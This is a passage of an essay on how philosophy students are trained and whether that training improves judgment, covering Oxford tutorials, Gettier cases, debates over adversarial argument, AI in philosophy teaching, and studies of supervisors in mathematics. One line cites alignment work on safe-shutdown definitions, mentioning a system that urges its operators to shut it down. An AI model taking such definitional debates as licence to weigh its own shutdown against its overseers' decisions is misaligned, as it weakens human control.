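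Essays have since replaced the examinations in the University of Oxford's *BPhil in Philosophy*. Students now submit four essays of up to 5,000 words, spread across theoretical philosophy, practical philosophy and the history of philosophy, and then a thesis of up to 30,000 words. In each of the first four terms, they normally get four hours of one-on-one supervision. The student and supervisor agree on a topic before each meeting, and the student writes an essay on it (University of Oxford, 2024). This is still a tutorial, but the student now helps to choose the question. Students get only four supervisions for the thesis and have to do most of the revising on their own.

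Daniel Dennett, later a well-known philosopher of mind, arrived in 1963 to study with Ryle. In *Daniel Dennett*, his memoir for Philosophy Now, he recalls trying to provoke Ryle with elaborate criticisms of Ryle's own ideas. Ryle never fought back. He agreed with the good points as if they were discussing somebody else's ideas, and got Dennett thinking about how they could repair what was left. Dennett told other students that Ryle was wonderful at encouraging him but had taught him no philosophy. But just before submitting his thesis, he compared it with an early draft and saw Ryle's influence on every page.

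Dennett could not say how this had happened, which fits Polanyi's idea that apprentices learn more than anyone tells them. His account is one man's memory of an exceptional teacher, but the comparison with his own draft makes it better evidence than most tributes to a supervisor.

### Seminars, talks and written comments

In a graduate seminar, students bring their own papers and criticize each other's. Cambridge's master's course holds a weekly seminar of this kind for two terms, according to the course description on University Compare. The teacher's main job is to keep the discussion on the argument and to raise what the students have missed. Presenters learn where others misunderstand them and can fix those passages before an examiner reads the paper. All the students get regular practice at making objections.

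Talks work similarly, with a larger and less forgiving audience. At a philosophy conference, the questions often matter more than the lecture and may last an hour. IAI's *Should We Do Philosophy In Dialogue or Debate?* describes questioners proposing counterexamples, alleging fallacies and pointing out ambiguities, over several turns of reply. Audience members raise a hand to ask a new question and a finger to ask a follow-up. The chair does not rule on who is right, and the two sides may disagree about whether an objection was fair. A student in the audience can learn a lot about how to object, but can't rely on the outcome to tell which side was right.

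Joseph Heath, a philosopher in Toronto, gives a good example in *Adversarialism in Philosophy*, from In Due Course. A colleague argued in a talk that Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which seems to set out duties that hold whatever the consequences, is really about consequences, and he interpreted each of the major rights this way. Heath asked how someone who believed in such duties could word a right so that it resisted this interpretation. The colleague was stumped, and admitted afterward that he had never thought about it. If every possible wording would fit his theory, its fit with the actual rights gives it little support.

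Written comments are slower and more detailed than objections in a seminar. Dennett's undergraduate thesis at Harvard attacked the work of W. V. Quine, who was one of its examiners. Quine arrived with about half a dozen single-spaced pages of comments, conceding a few important points and arguing against others. Justin Weinberg, who edits the philosophy news site Daily Nous, titled a post about graduate advising *Simply a matter of not letting the student get away with anything* (Weinberg, 2026). The title comes from a description of advising that covers style as well as philosophy. A student who gets comments like Quine's has to revise the text line by line, and can't rely on a quick reply that satisfied a seminar.

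### One definition and its counterexamples

The best-known exchange of objections in modern philosophy concerns the definition of knowledge. On a view that many philosophers once accepted, a person knows something if and only if:

- it is true;
- the person believes it;
- the person is justified in believing it.

In 1963 Edmund Gettier published a three-page paper against this definition. In one of his cases, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his own pocket. His belief is true and he has good reasons for it, but he is right by luck, and most philosophers agree that he doesn't know it. The case is a *counterexample* to the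 definition because Smith's belief meets all three conditions without being knowledge.

Gettier assumed that people can be justified in believing something false, as Smith is about Jones. Someone could save the definition by denying this, but then only evidence that guarantees the truth would justify a belief, and people would know very little about the world. Accepting an unwelcome result to defend a view is legitimate, and philosophers call it "biting the bullet", but most of them won't accept this result.

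A more attractive repair adds a fourth condition, that the belief must not rest on a false premise. Smith reasoned from the false premise that Jones would get the job, so the new definition correctly excludes his belief.

In 1976, Alvin Goldman published a case that is a problem for this repair. Henry is driving through the countryside, sees a barn and believes it is a barn. He doesn't know that the area is full of fake barns, which are only fronts that look real from the road, and he happens to be looking at the only real one. Henry hasn't reasoned from anything false, since he simply looked. Yet many philosophers think he doesn't know that it is a barn, because he would have believed the same thing if he had been looking at a fake.

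A defender of the repair can reply that Henry relied on a *hidden premise*, that things in the area that look like barns are barns. This premise is false, so the fourth condition excludes him after all. The critic can answer with a *dilemma*, an argument that every available option leads to trouble. If only the steps someone consciously reasons through count as premises, Henry has no false premise, and the definition wrongly includes him. If everything a person takes for granted counts, the definition excludes far too much, because almost everyone takes something false for granted.

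Someone can know a conclusion even if they consciously reasoned to it from a false premise. In Ted Warfield's 2005 example, a speaker counts 53 people in the room and concludes that 100 handouts will be enough. There are really 52 people, because one changed seats during the count and was counted twice. The speaker surely still knows that there are enough handouts.

A defender might now draw a *distinction* between false premises that the conclusion needs and those it doesn't. The handouts are enough for 52 people as well as for 53, but Smith's only reason for his belief is his mistake about Jones. The defender could also *weaken the claim* so that the fourth condition covers only beliefs reached by reasoning, and leave Henry's belief, which comes from sight, to another theory. Or the defender can accept the unwelcome result, as some philosophers do, and insist that Henry does know, since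 he is looking straight at a barn in good light.

Philosophers still have no agreed definition of knowledge, but they learned from the exchange that luck can enter through a person's reasoning, as in Smith's case, or through his surroundings, as in Henry's. A condition that deals with one kind of luck may do nothing about the other.

Alignment theorists argue in the same ways. A system that foresees a disaster and urges its operators to press the off switch is a counterexample to Thornley's definition of safe shutdown. Thorstad weakened the claim by limiting the requirement to specified circumstances.

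### Which objections matter

Beginners tend to treat all objections as equal. The Oxford guide has a test for separating important objections, which also threaten similar positions, from minor ones, which a small change can answer while leaving the main point intact.

Suppose a student objects that Smith isn't justified, because company presidents sometimes lie. This objection is minor, because the problem returns once we give Smith better evidence, such as a signed letter from the whole board. Gettier's own objection still holds when the whole story changes. Someone who checks the time on a stopped clock, at a moment when it happens to be right, is also justified and also lucky. Any definition that allows people to be justified in believing something false has to deal with such cases.

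The test does not always give a quick answer. The fourth condition seemed to resolve Gettier's case with one small change, until Goldman's barn example showed that the problem was more fundamental. The guide acknowledges that identifying the main point of a position takes judgment, and it expects students to improve with regular practice.

A supervisor can help by asking how the other side would reply and whether the objection would survive that reply. Word limits also help, since a student with room for two objections has to decide which ones to cut. Heath adds that teachers spend much time getting students to describe a position clearly and charitably before they criticize it. An objection to a careless version of a view usually fails, because a defender can answer it by restating the view properly.

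### Where a thesis topic comes from

A mathematics supervisor can keep a list of open questions, some of which a newcomer might answer in a year or two. Philosophy has few questions like that. Nobody expects a doctoral student to settle its central problems, so the student has to find a narrower claim to defend, often by starting from an objection to somebody else's view.

Dennett read one of Quine's books overnight in his first year at college and decided that Quine was "very, very interesting – but wrong", although he couldn't yet say why. He worked on the answer until he graduated. He avoided having Quine as his supervisor, because Quine would probably refute him before he had written it all down. He chose Dagfinn Føllesdal instead, who only steered him gently away from his most doubtful claims. Dennett took another idea to Oxford, about why colors and smells seem to us as they do. Students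 at Harvard had found it repugnant, and those at Oxford found it even stranger. He then tried to build on a 1960 paper by Hilary Putnam, but Putnam's next two papers each overtook his work.

When a graduate student asked for help in Leiter Reports' *Choosing a Dissertation Supervisor*, most of the advice assumed that students find their own topics. One person recommended starting with several topics and letting the choice of supervisor decide which to pursue, even if it wasn't the student's favorite. Christopher Gauker thought students should write on a topic only if they could find a supervisor who knew a lot about it, because otherwise they would not reach the point where new work begins. Both suggestions limit the student's freedom, but the supervisor doesn't assign the question in either case.

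Students can also try out a topic before the doctorate. Those who go on from the BPhil to Oxford's doctorate may include their whole BPhil thesis, which can supply 30,000 of the doctoral thesis's 75,000 words. By then they have defended a version of the idea at least once, and the supervisor has had some chance to see how well they choose problems. Philosophy students practice this choice earlier than most mathematics students, but they risk spending longer on bad problems.

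### Moulton's criticism of the adversary method

Many philosophers dislike the way their subject handles objections. In *A Paradigm of Philosophy*, an essay first published in 1983, Janice Moulton (2003) criticized what she called the "Adversary Paradigm". This is the belief that the best or only way to evaluate a philosophical claim is to expose it to the strongest possible opposition, usually in the form of counterexamples. She objected to the method's dominance because it leads philosophers to neglect other kinds of reasoning, but she did not want to abolish the method.

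Moulton's main example was an argument about abortion by Judith Jarvis Thomson. In Thomson's thought experiment, you wake up to find that strangers have connected your body to a famous violinist, who will die unless you stay connected for nine months. Thomson thinks you have the right to disconnect yourself. She grants her opponents that a fetus is a person, and uses the violinist to show that it doesn't follow that abortion is wrong. Moulton called the paper excellent and said no argument could be more effective against an opponent.

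But a person deciding whether to have an abortion also has to consider things like what kind of life the child would have and what they owe to their family and friends. A philosopher builds a counterexample by picking out a few features of a problem and finding a clearer case that shares them. If the right answer depends on how all the features interact, any simpler case will leave out something that matters. Moulton concluded that counterexamples can rule out a principle or an argument but cannot show which principle should replace it.

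She also doubted that the method changes minds. People who lose a public argument can blame their performance and keep the belief. Socrates, whom philosophers often cite as the model for the method, looked for premises the other person would accept, because he wanted to convince that person rather than an audience.

Heath's defense starts from confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what we already believe. Scientists have controls and replication to guard against it, but philosophers have very little except each other. He compares them with surgeons, who ask gentle questions after a research talk because they expect journal referees to catch the mistakes. When surgeons review how patients were treated in their own hospital, where there is no other check, they are much more willing to ask hard questions.

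This is a strong argument for having critics, particularly in a field like alignment theory, where experiments settle few questions, but a weaker defense of how philosophers behave. Heath himself separates adversarial questions from personal hostility and regrets how common the hostility is. Moulton could accept his point about bias and still want students to learn other ways of evaluating an argument, such as asking which premises would make it a good one.

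### Winning, losing and the rules of discussion

Phyllis Rooney went further than Moulton in *Philosophy, Adversarial Argumentation, and Embattled Reason* (2010). She takes up Trudy Govier's distinction between "ancillary" adversariality, which means rudeness and hostility, and a "minimal" kind that comes with any disagreement. Govier thought the minimal kind harmless, but Rooney thinks even polite talk of opponents misdescribes what happens. If you persuade me that I was wrong, we say you won, but I am the one who has learned something, because I have replaced a probably false belief with a probably true one while you still believe what you did before.

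A fatal objection in the first year saves a doctoral student a lot of wasted work, but the same objection at the defense can keep the student from getting the degree. Supervisors therefore have good reason to look for the most serious objections early.

Rooney connects combative argument with the shortage of women in philosophy. In 2009 women made up about 20% of academic philosophers in the United States and Britain. Helen Beebee, who then directed the British Philosophical Association, remembered giving seminar papers as a doctoral student and being terrified that the audience would beat her "to a pulp" intellectually. Heath replies that law is just as adversarial and doesn't seem to deter many women. Rooney had already noted that women made up nearly half of new law students, and took this as a sign that there were causes particular to philosophy, including its long history of treating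 reason as masculine. We can't tell from these figures how much of the shortage is due to combative argument rather than other causes.

David Chalmers, a philosopher at NYU, tried to change philosophers' behavior directly with a list of norms, *Guidelines for Respectful, Constructive, and Inclusive Philosophical Discussion*. He tells people not to interrupt, to object to theses rather than people, and to leave open the possibility that the speaker has a reply. They needn't keep pressing an objection until the speaker concedes. Under his norms, the chair rather than the speaker picks the questioners and gives priority to those who have not yet spoken, and each person asks one question at a time.

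The physicist Sean Carroll, on his blog Preposterous Universe, found the guidelines hard to object to and noticed that people routinely break many of them even in fairly civil discussions. A writer on the blog Against Professional Philosophy ridiculed them and complained that they still treat philosophy as a debate. Heath worries that a questioner who begins by carefully restating the speaker's view can make the speaker more nervous, because it sounds like a trap. Rutgers links to the guidelines in its *Norms of Professional Conduct*, but adopting guidelines doesn't show that students learn more under them.

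### "How is this paper philosophy?"

In *How Is This Paper Philosophy?* (2012), Kristie Dotson objects to the question in her title, which philosophers ask before they get to a paper's argument. The question assumes that all philosophers share one set of standards and that these apply equally to everyone's work. Dotson argues that people who work on unusual topics constantly have to show that their work belongs to the subject at all. She calls this a "culture of justification" and thinks it helps explain why so few people from underrepresented groups stay in philosophy. She cites an estimate that fewer than 30 Black women with doctorates in philosophy were working in North American philosophy departments. Dotson wants philosophers to recognize several traditions and ways of judging work, and to value what a paper contributes to problems that matter to different groups.

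The logician Graham Priest largely agrees with Dotson. His *In the Same Way That This One Is* (2012) adds the example of logics in which a contradiction does not imply every other statement. Computer scientists and mathematicians accepted these logics, while many philosophers ignored or ridiculed them. He still advises doctoral students who want to write on Asian philosophy to be able to teach something else, because few departments will hire them for it. But he thinks that Dotson's real target is orthodoxy, that philosophers should still have to justify their views, and that critics can test ideas without being confrontational. *Toward a Consistent Praxis* raises the more technical objection that Dotson's call for many standards is itself a single standard for everybody, and considers whether distinguishing two levels of claim could answer the objection.

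A supervisor of an unusual thesis has to separate objections to the argument from doubts about whether the work counts as philosophy. An objection gives the student something to repair. The doubts may reflect the job market more than the work itself, but the student still needs to hear about them.

### Does the practice teach students to build?

The most serious objection to copying this training is that it teaches students to attack other people's ideas rather than develop their own. Moulton noticed that many philosophy papers spend most of their length on other people's mistakes, then end with a sketch of an alternative too vague to refute. Heath defends the method, but his years of discussions with philosophers give evidence for the same objection. He says, with some exaggeration, that when he is trying to build a model, economists will at least sometimes suggest another way to do it,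 but philosophers "never have any positive suggestions".

The charge fits talks better than tutorials and supervision. A questioner at a talk has a minute or two and no duty to solve the speaker's problem. A tutorial essay has to propose an answer, a thesis has to defend one for tens of thousands of words, and Ryle spent his meetings with Dennett looking for repairs. The exchange about knowledge also alternated between criticism and construction, since someone had to propose the fourth condition before Goldman's barn example could challenge it. Priest accepts that some philosophers may mainly build theories while others mainly criticize them. That may suit a whole profession, but a student who learns to do only one will find it hard to write a thesis.

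None of this measures what students can do by the end of their training or whether the training improves their judgment. A mentor who copies only the seminar and the talk will copy the parts in which students do the least constructive work. One easy remedy is to ask anyone who raises an objection to suggest a repair too, even if the repair fails.

### Essays and objections from AI in 2025 and 2026

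All this training assumes that students wrote the work they bring, and by 2026 teachers could no longer count on that. The philosopher Victor Kumar writes in *AI Is Killing Higher Ed. Here's How to Save It* (2026) that work by the best AI models now easily passes even in advanced courses.

Some departments responded with bans. The philosophy faculty at Trinity College in Hartford, Connecticut, voted unanimously to forbid students to use AI for any purpose in their courses, including summarizing the reading, coming up with ideas and writing (Weinberg, *Philosophy Department Bans AI Use*, 2026). Edinburgh's philosophers prohibit AI by default in writing, revising and editing assessed work, including postgraduate dissertations, but whoever runs a course can set a different policy (Daily Nous, *Does Your Department Have an AI Policy?*, 2026).

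Bans on AI use are hard to enforce. In *Overwhelming Cheating*, Weinberg (2026) relays one instructor's account of an online course that began with 24 students. Seven dropped out as soon as they heard there would be live oral exams, and four more did almost no work. The instructor reported ten of the remaining thirteen for cheating with AI. Weinberg warns that this may be an extreme case.

Other teachers changed the assignments. In Daily Nous' *You Don't Need an AI Policy* (2025), one teacher describes grading take-home essays only for completion, then having students write very similar essays in class for 60% of the grade. Matthew Hammerton, a philosopher, and Jacqueline Ho, a sociologist, both at Singapore Management University, would keep the take-home essay and add an oral assessment, with lower marks for students who can't explain what they wrote. Their proposal resembles the Oxford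 tutorial, in which students have always had to defend their essays in person. Oxford's BPhil has moved away from in-person assessment since Dennett's time, when students sat three difficult examinations within a few weeks.

A student can now get ten objections to a draft from AI before any person has read it, which could help a student without good critics nearby. Trinity's ban rules this out, while Edinburgh's list of prohibited uses does not mention it. Students who always get their objections from a model will have less practice in thinking of them, a danger Koberda calls premature offloading. They will still have to decide which objections matter, and the Oxford guide says that regularly setting out and discussing arguments should make students better at this. There is little good evidence so far on whether students who get objections from AI become better or worse at judging them.

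Professional philosophers have not given their students a clear example of how to use AI. Maximilian Noichl estimated in Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026) that 12% of the philosophy published in 2026 involved some help from AI, though the figure depends on the detection software and on how many false alarms it allows. In December the Marc Sanders Foundation announced a one-time prize for essays in the philosophy of mind that may use AI, alongside its usual prize. Weinberg reports in *Sanders Foundation Adds New Prize for 2027* (2026) that entrants must remove anything that would reveal what help they had, so the judges will assess the arguments without knowing whether a person or an AI thought of them.

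## Does philosophical training improve judgment?

By the end of a philosophy doctorate, a student has spent years answering objections and can probably answer them well, but the student's views may still be false. Suppose one student argues that the mind is entirely physical, another argues that it isn't, and both satisfy their examiners. At least one of them is wrong, but philosophers have no agreed way to find out which. Mathematicians can check a proof, and they mostly agree about whether an ordinary one works. In philosophy, training might make people better at defending what they already believe without bringing them closer to the truth.

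### Reasoning tests

Nobody can grade philosophers' conclusions, but researchers can test their reasoning on questions that have right answers. Philosophy students do well on these, though they may have reasoned well before they studied any philosophy. *Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers* (Prinzing and Vazquez, 2025) gives an example of a trick question: if 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, how long do 100 machines take to make 100 widgets? Many people say 100 minutes, but each machine makes one widget in 5 minutes, so the answer is 5. People who have studied philosophy get such questions right more often than others, but so did students in the first week of an introductory philosophy course.

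Prinzing and Vazquez used survey records of 649,511 students at 804 American colleges and universities, including 4,843 philosophy majors, to separate the effect of studying philosophy from the effect of who chooses to study it. Students reported their scores on the SAT, a college admission test, when they arrived. Those who graduated between 1994 and 2004 also reported any scores on the GRE and the LSAT, the admission tests for American graduate schools and law schools. Students who graduated later rated their own curiosity, rigor and open-mindedness at the start and end of college. The researchers then compared philosophy majors with other students who had started with the same scores.

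| Measure at the end of college | Philosophy majors' advantage, in standard deviations | Rank of philosophy among majors |
|---|---|---|
| GRE, verbal | 0.48 (573 points against 540) | 1st of 57 |
| LSAT | 0.35 (157 points against 155) | 1st of 57 |
| GRE, quantitative | No significant difference | 30th of 57 |
| Self-rated habits of mind | 0.24 | 1st of 62 |
| Self-rated openness to other views | 0.21 | 6th of 62 |

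An advantage of 0.48 means that the average philosophy major did better than roughly two-thirds of comparable students in other subjects. Students with verbal SAT scores one standard deviation higher had 57% greater odds of majoring in philosophy. The comparison adjusts for that difference, but the SAT has no section on logical reasoning, so students who arrived with a talent for logic could account for some of the LSAT result. Students who chose philosophy might also have improved faster than their classmates even if they had studied something else. Prinzing and Vazquez checked whether only the best philosophy students took the GRE and LSAT, and found no sign of it.

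This is good evidence that studying philosophy improves some kinds of reasoning, including the kind a reader needs to spot an invalid step. But it covers undergraduates, and the case for doctoral students is weaker. In an earlier review, *Does Studying Philosophy Make People Better Thinkers?* (2024), the same two philosophers found that people with philosophical training were more logical, reflective and open-minded on average, but not at the highest levels of education. Test scores also don't show how people use the skill. In a popular article about their results, Vazquez and Prinzing acknowledge that philosophy majors might use it "in the service of truth and justice" or for personal gain.

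### Trolleys and epidemics

Another way to test judgment is to see whether it depends on things that shouldn't matter. *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) compared 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all doctorates, with 921 who had graduate degrees in other subjects.

Each person rated two ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar, on a scale from extremely good to extremely bad. In one case, someone flips a switch that sends the boxcar down a sidetrack, where it kills one person. In the other, someone either pushes a hiker into the boxcar's path or pulls a lever that drops a person there. Philosophers have argued about such cases, called trolley problems, for decades. Some think the two actions are equally acceptable and others think pushing is worse, but nobody thinks the answer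 should depend on which case you read first.

The order of the cases affected people's ratings. Of the people who read the pushing case, 24% rated it the same as the switch case when the switch case came first, and 45% did so when the switch case came second. The philosophers shifted about as much as everyone else. In one analysis their shift was slightly smaller, but the difference was not statistically significant.

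Schwitzgebel and Cushman also tested the effect of wording. In one of their cases, a disease will kill 800 people unless the authorities act. Program A saves 200. Program B has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise saves nobody, so on average it also saves 200. Other participants read the same choice described in terms of deaths, with 600 people dying under Program A. Across this case and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble when the wording was about lives saved and 79% when it was about deaths. The figures for non-philosophers were 43% and 83%.

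Half of the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long over the trolley cases as the other participants, but order and wording affected them just as much. Philosophers who claimed expertise on these problems did no better, and neither did those who said their opinions were already stable. Among professors specializing in ethics, the share who rated the two trolley cases equally rose from 26% to 56% when the order changed, compared with 42% to 52% among the other philosophers. That comparison included only 99 ethicists, so they may not really be more suggestible, but the result doesn't support the idea that specialists are immune to order effects.

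Philosophers may be more inclined than non-philosophers to defend a verdict they have just given by adjusting a principle to fit it, though the evidence is mixed. Participants also said whether it is morally better or worse to harm someone in a personal, face-to-face way. Among philosophers who had read the lever case, 32% called personal harm better, compared with 22% of those who had read about pushing the hiker. Non-philosophers showed no detectable shift. However, an effect of order on another principle, which the same researchers found among philosophers in 2012, did not reappear in 2015.

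The trolley result itself is reliable. Bourget and Chalmers's *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023) replicated it in a survey of 1,785 philosophers. Among those who would not push a man off a footbridge to save five people, 84% of those who answered the trolley question first would turn the trolley, compared with 67% of those who answered the footbridge question first. Bourget and Chalmers also looked for order effects between every pair of their 100 questions. Only one other pair showed a result comparably unlikely to arise by chance, and it may have been a fluke. Trolley problems seem to be unusually prone to order effects, and philosophers' views on most subjects are probably steadier.

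### What philosophers might be expert in

These experiments matter because philosophers often treat their own reactions to invented cases as evidence. Gettier's argument, for example, depends on readers agreeing that Smith doesn't know that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. When critics pointed out that ordinary people's reactions vary with irrelevant details, some philosophers replied that professionals are more reliable. According to Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), this "expertise defense" requires that philosophers' reactions differ from other people's and that irrelevant factors be less likely to influence them. The trolley results are evidence that philosophers don't meet the second condition. So is *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility* (2011), in which Schulz, Cokely and Feltz found that experts' judgments about free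 will varied with their personalities.

The supposed bias may be reasonable. David Mandel suggested in 2014 that, when 600 lives are at stake, people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". On that reading, the safe program is better in the first wording and worse in the second. But then each wording should have had the same effect whether people read it first or second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found instead that answers to the second case moved toward the answers people gave under the opposite wording. Experts, who know that the numbers are supposed to be exact, should also have been less affected.

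A more plausible defense is that a survey doesn't capture how philosophers work. Someone who writes about a case may spend months comparing it with variations and hearing objections, whereas these participants answered alone, within a minute or two. Heath's defense of adversarial discussion, described earlier, relies on other people to catch a philosopher's biases, which the experiments didn't allow. Schwitzgebel and Cushman themselves suggest that feedback and social support might reduce bias better than individual reflection. If so, a seminar group may judge better than any of its members would alone, but none of these experiments compares the two.

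Philosophers might also be experts at handling arguments rather than at reacting to cases. The psychologist Deanna Kuhn found in 1991 that philosophy graduate students were much better at evaluating arguments and evidence than several comparison groups, including schoolteachers. Departments may have admitted them for that ability, so the finding doesn't show that they learned it in graduate school. But if this is right and philosophers are no better than others at judging cases, an argument that relies on such a judgment gains nothing from its author's training.

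Philosophers have not settled whether training in their field improves judgment. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise* reports a survey of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries. The vast majority believed that moral expertise exists and that philosophical training contributes to it, but they disagreed about what moral expertise is. Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), who ran a large online study of moral philosophers, described the issue as "anything but settled" in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*.

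### How far philosophers agree

If philosophical questions have right answers and training helps people find them, trained philosophers should tend to agree. Bourget and Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers to take their 2020 survey, and 23% completed it. About 80% of those who answered the question accepted or leaned toward the view that the external world exists and we can know about it. They were far more divided on most other large questions. 52% thought the mind is physical and 32% thought it isn't. Each of the three main theories of ethics had between 31% and 37% support, and some people chose more than one.

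Philosophers agree more on what is false than on what is true. In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014), Chalmers gives the standard example, Gettier's result that knowledge is not simply justified true belief. Yet six years later, 24% of those who answered the survey's question about knowledge accepted or leaned toward the justified-true-belief definition. Some may have had a stricter sense of "justified" in mind, but the result still has less support than its reputation suggests.

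Chalmers compares philosophy's record with that of mathematics. Of the 23 problems David Hilbert posed in 1900, about ten had clear solutions by the time Chalmers wrote, and seven had partial ones. Philosophers had not reached general agreement on any of the problems in Bertrand Russell's 1912 book *The Problems of Philosophy*. Chalmers leaves the full explanation open but thinks part of it is that nearly every argument for a positive answer has a premise that opponents can deny without giving up much.

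A famous argument about consciousness shows how this works. It concerns "zombies", imaginary creatures that are physically identical to people but have no experiences.

1. We can conceive of zombies without contradiction.
2. If we can conceive of them in this way, they are possible.
3. If they are possible, consciousness is not purely physical.

In the 2020 survey, 16% of philosophers said zombies are inconceivable, which denies the first premise. Another 37% said they are conceivable but not possible, which denies the second. A further 24% said they are possible, and the rest gave other answers. Philosophers can hold any of these three views without making a mistake in logic. They learn from the argument what else their view commits them to, and Chalmers calls the usual outcome "sophisticated disagreement". Philosophers can therefore be good at reasoning tests, which supply the premises,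 and still disagree about almost everything important.

Disagreement among philosophers doesn't prove that they have bad judgment. Chalmers points out that when someone finds a decisive method for answering a philosophical question, the question often moves to a new subject, as happened with physics and psychology, leaving philosophy with the questions nobody knows how to settle. He also thinks philosophers can often agree that an argument is good, meaning that it might persuade someone with no prior view, even when it doesn't persuade them. Carlsmith made a similar claim about what counts as good work. It may well be true, but the surveys didn't cover it.

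Still, philosophers seem reluctant to rely on one another's conclusions. *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) notes that they divide big questions into small technical ones, as scientists do, even though many of them doubt that anyone should settle a philosophical question on an expert's word. Dividing the work this way makes sense only if they can use each other's findings.

Philosophers also rarely change sides. Among people who took both the 2009 and 2020 surveys, support for most positions moved by less than two percentage points relative to the alternatives, though some individual switches may have cancelled out. Specialists are not an obvious authority either. In the philosophy of religion, 78% of specialists believed in God, compared with 17% of other philosophers. Specialists may have studied the arguments more carefully, or believers may be more likely to choose the field, and the survey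 can't be used to separate these explanations.

### Views and place of training

If judgment passes from supervisor to student, philosophers' views might depend on where they trained. The 2020 survey found only weak links of this kind. The strongest correlations between a view and the region of someone's doctorate were about 0.12 to 0.2, and a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4% of the variation in a view. Philosophers with British doctorates were somewhat more likely to think that knowledge has no analysis, and those with American doctorates were slightly more likely to believe in God.

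Training may not account for even that much. American nationality predicted belief in God about as well as an American doctorate did, so upbringing could explain the link. But each region contains many departments that disagree with each other, so regional averages could hide a particular supervisor's strong influence. Chalmers thinks the distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact was unpopular for decades partly because Quine, who attacked it, had power in the profession and influenced graduate students. By 2009, 65% of philosophers surveyed accepted the distinction.

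### Choosing questions

No study has measured whether philosophical training makes people better at choosing what to work on. In the admission tests, the trolley experiments and the surveys, people answered questions that someone else had chosen. No one has tested whether doctoral students get better at telling a serious objection from a minor one, either, which is much of what their supervisors try to teach.

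Researchers could give students at the start and end of a doctorate the same new paper and a dozen objections to it, then ask them to pick the few that matter. Senior philosophers would be the obvious people to decide which answers were right, but students who came to agree with them might have acquired either better judgment or just the profession's tastes.

Alignment theory offers a partial way around this problem, because later experiments sometimes test its arguments. Mentors could ask people with and without philosophical training to predict how a disputed question about AI systems will turn out, and which objections will hold up, before anyone can run the experiment. This method would cover only questions that experiments can eventually test, but it would not depend on senior theorists to judge the answers.

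## How much does the supervisor affect a student's success?

To measure what a supervisor does for a student, researchers need to know who supervised whom and what became of the students. Surveys of philosophers' views can't show this. Mathematics has unusually full records of this kind, so much of the evidence comes from that field. The evidence covers jobs, publications, prizes and numbers of students, which are at best indirect signs of good judgment.

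### Family trees of mathematicians

An academic genealogy is a family tree of researchers, with supervisors as parents and their students as children. The main one for mathematics is the Mathematics Genealogy Project, which North Dakota State University maintains. It lists each person's supervisor, university and year of doctorate, and often the title and subject of their thesis.

Visitors to the website supply most of the data, according to *Computational Prosopography across a Millennium* (2026). A core team reviews every change (Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues, *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, 2018). When Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck downloaded the database for *A genealogical approach to academic success* (2020), it held 196,667 people in 24 generations, the earliest from 1574. It has no data on how able the students were beforehand,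 how often they met their supervisors or what they learned.

### Teaching, selection and connections

Selection effects make a supervisor's record hard to interpret. Suppose that half of one supervisor's students would have found research posts whoever taught them, but only a fifth of another's would have. If the two teach equally well, the first will still look better. *Birth of prominent scientists* cites Diana Crane's finding that the best students worked under top researchers at leading universities and became the most productive scientists of the next generation. We would expect this if the top researchers taught well, but also if they just had first choice of students.

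A supervisor can also help a student without teaching, by writing to the right department or making introductions. Anyone who wants to copy successful supervisors needs to know how much of their record is due to teaching, because a short mentoring program can't easily copy their choice of students or their connections.

Researchers could separate the effects of teaching from those of selection by assigning students to supervisors at random. Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, consider this impossible in practice because it might harm students' careers. A mentoring program could try random selection on a small scale. If a mentor has four places and ten equally promising applicants, the program could choose four by lottery and later compare them with the six it turned away. It would take many rounds to learn much, but the comparison would be fairer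 than most of those below.

### Shuffling the family tree

Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral (2010), in *The role of mentorship on protégé performance*, asked whether students go on to supervise a similar number of students to their own supervisors, a number they called "fecundity". They studied 7,259 mathematicians from the Mathematics Genealogy Project who graduated between 1900 and 1960, the period with the most reliable records.

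Fecundity varies enormously. Malmgren and colleagues could describe it well by dividing mathematicians into "haves", who had the opportunity to supervise throughout their careers, and "have-nots". In their model, a mathematician takes on a first student with some fixed probability *q*, then a second with the same probability, and so on until the process stops. The chance of supervising exactly *k* students is therefore

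*p*(*k*) = *q*^*k* × (1 − *q*)

Their estimates put *q* at about 0.90 for the haves and 0.12 for the have-nots. So about 10% of the haves would supervise nobody and 13% would supervise at least twenty people, while 88% of the have-nots would supervise nobody. These probabilities showed no consistent change over the sixty years, but the share of mathematicians who were haves changed with the world wars and with growth in academic funding.

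To find out whether a student's fecundity depends on the supervisor, Malmgren and colleagues had to know what the family tree would look like if it didn't, so they had a computer shuffle the real one. If two supervisors each had a student who graduated in 1930, the computer could swap the two students. The swaps changed who supervised whom, but not how many students each person had or when those students graduated. After enough swaps, any remaining resemblance between supervisors and students is due to chance or to the period they lived in. The researchers made 1,000 trees this way, and another 1,000 in which the computer could swap students only if their supervisors had also graduated in the same year.

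They then sorted the real students by how many people their supervisor had supervised in all, and by how late in the supervisor's career they had graduated. Compared with the shuffled trees, three groups stood out:

- Students of supervisors with fewer than three students had 37% more students of their own than expected.
- Early students of supervisors with ten or more students had 29% more than expected.
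- Late students of supervisors with ten or more students had 31% fewer than expected.

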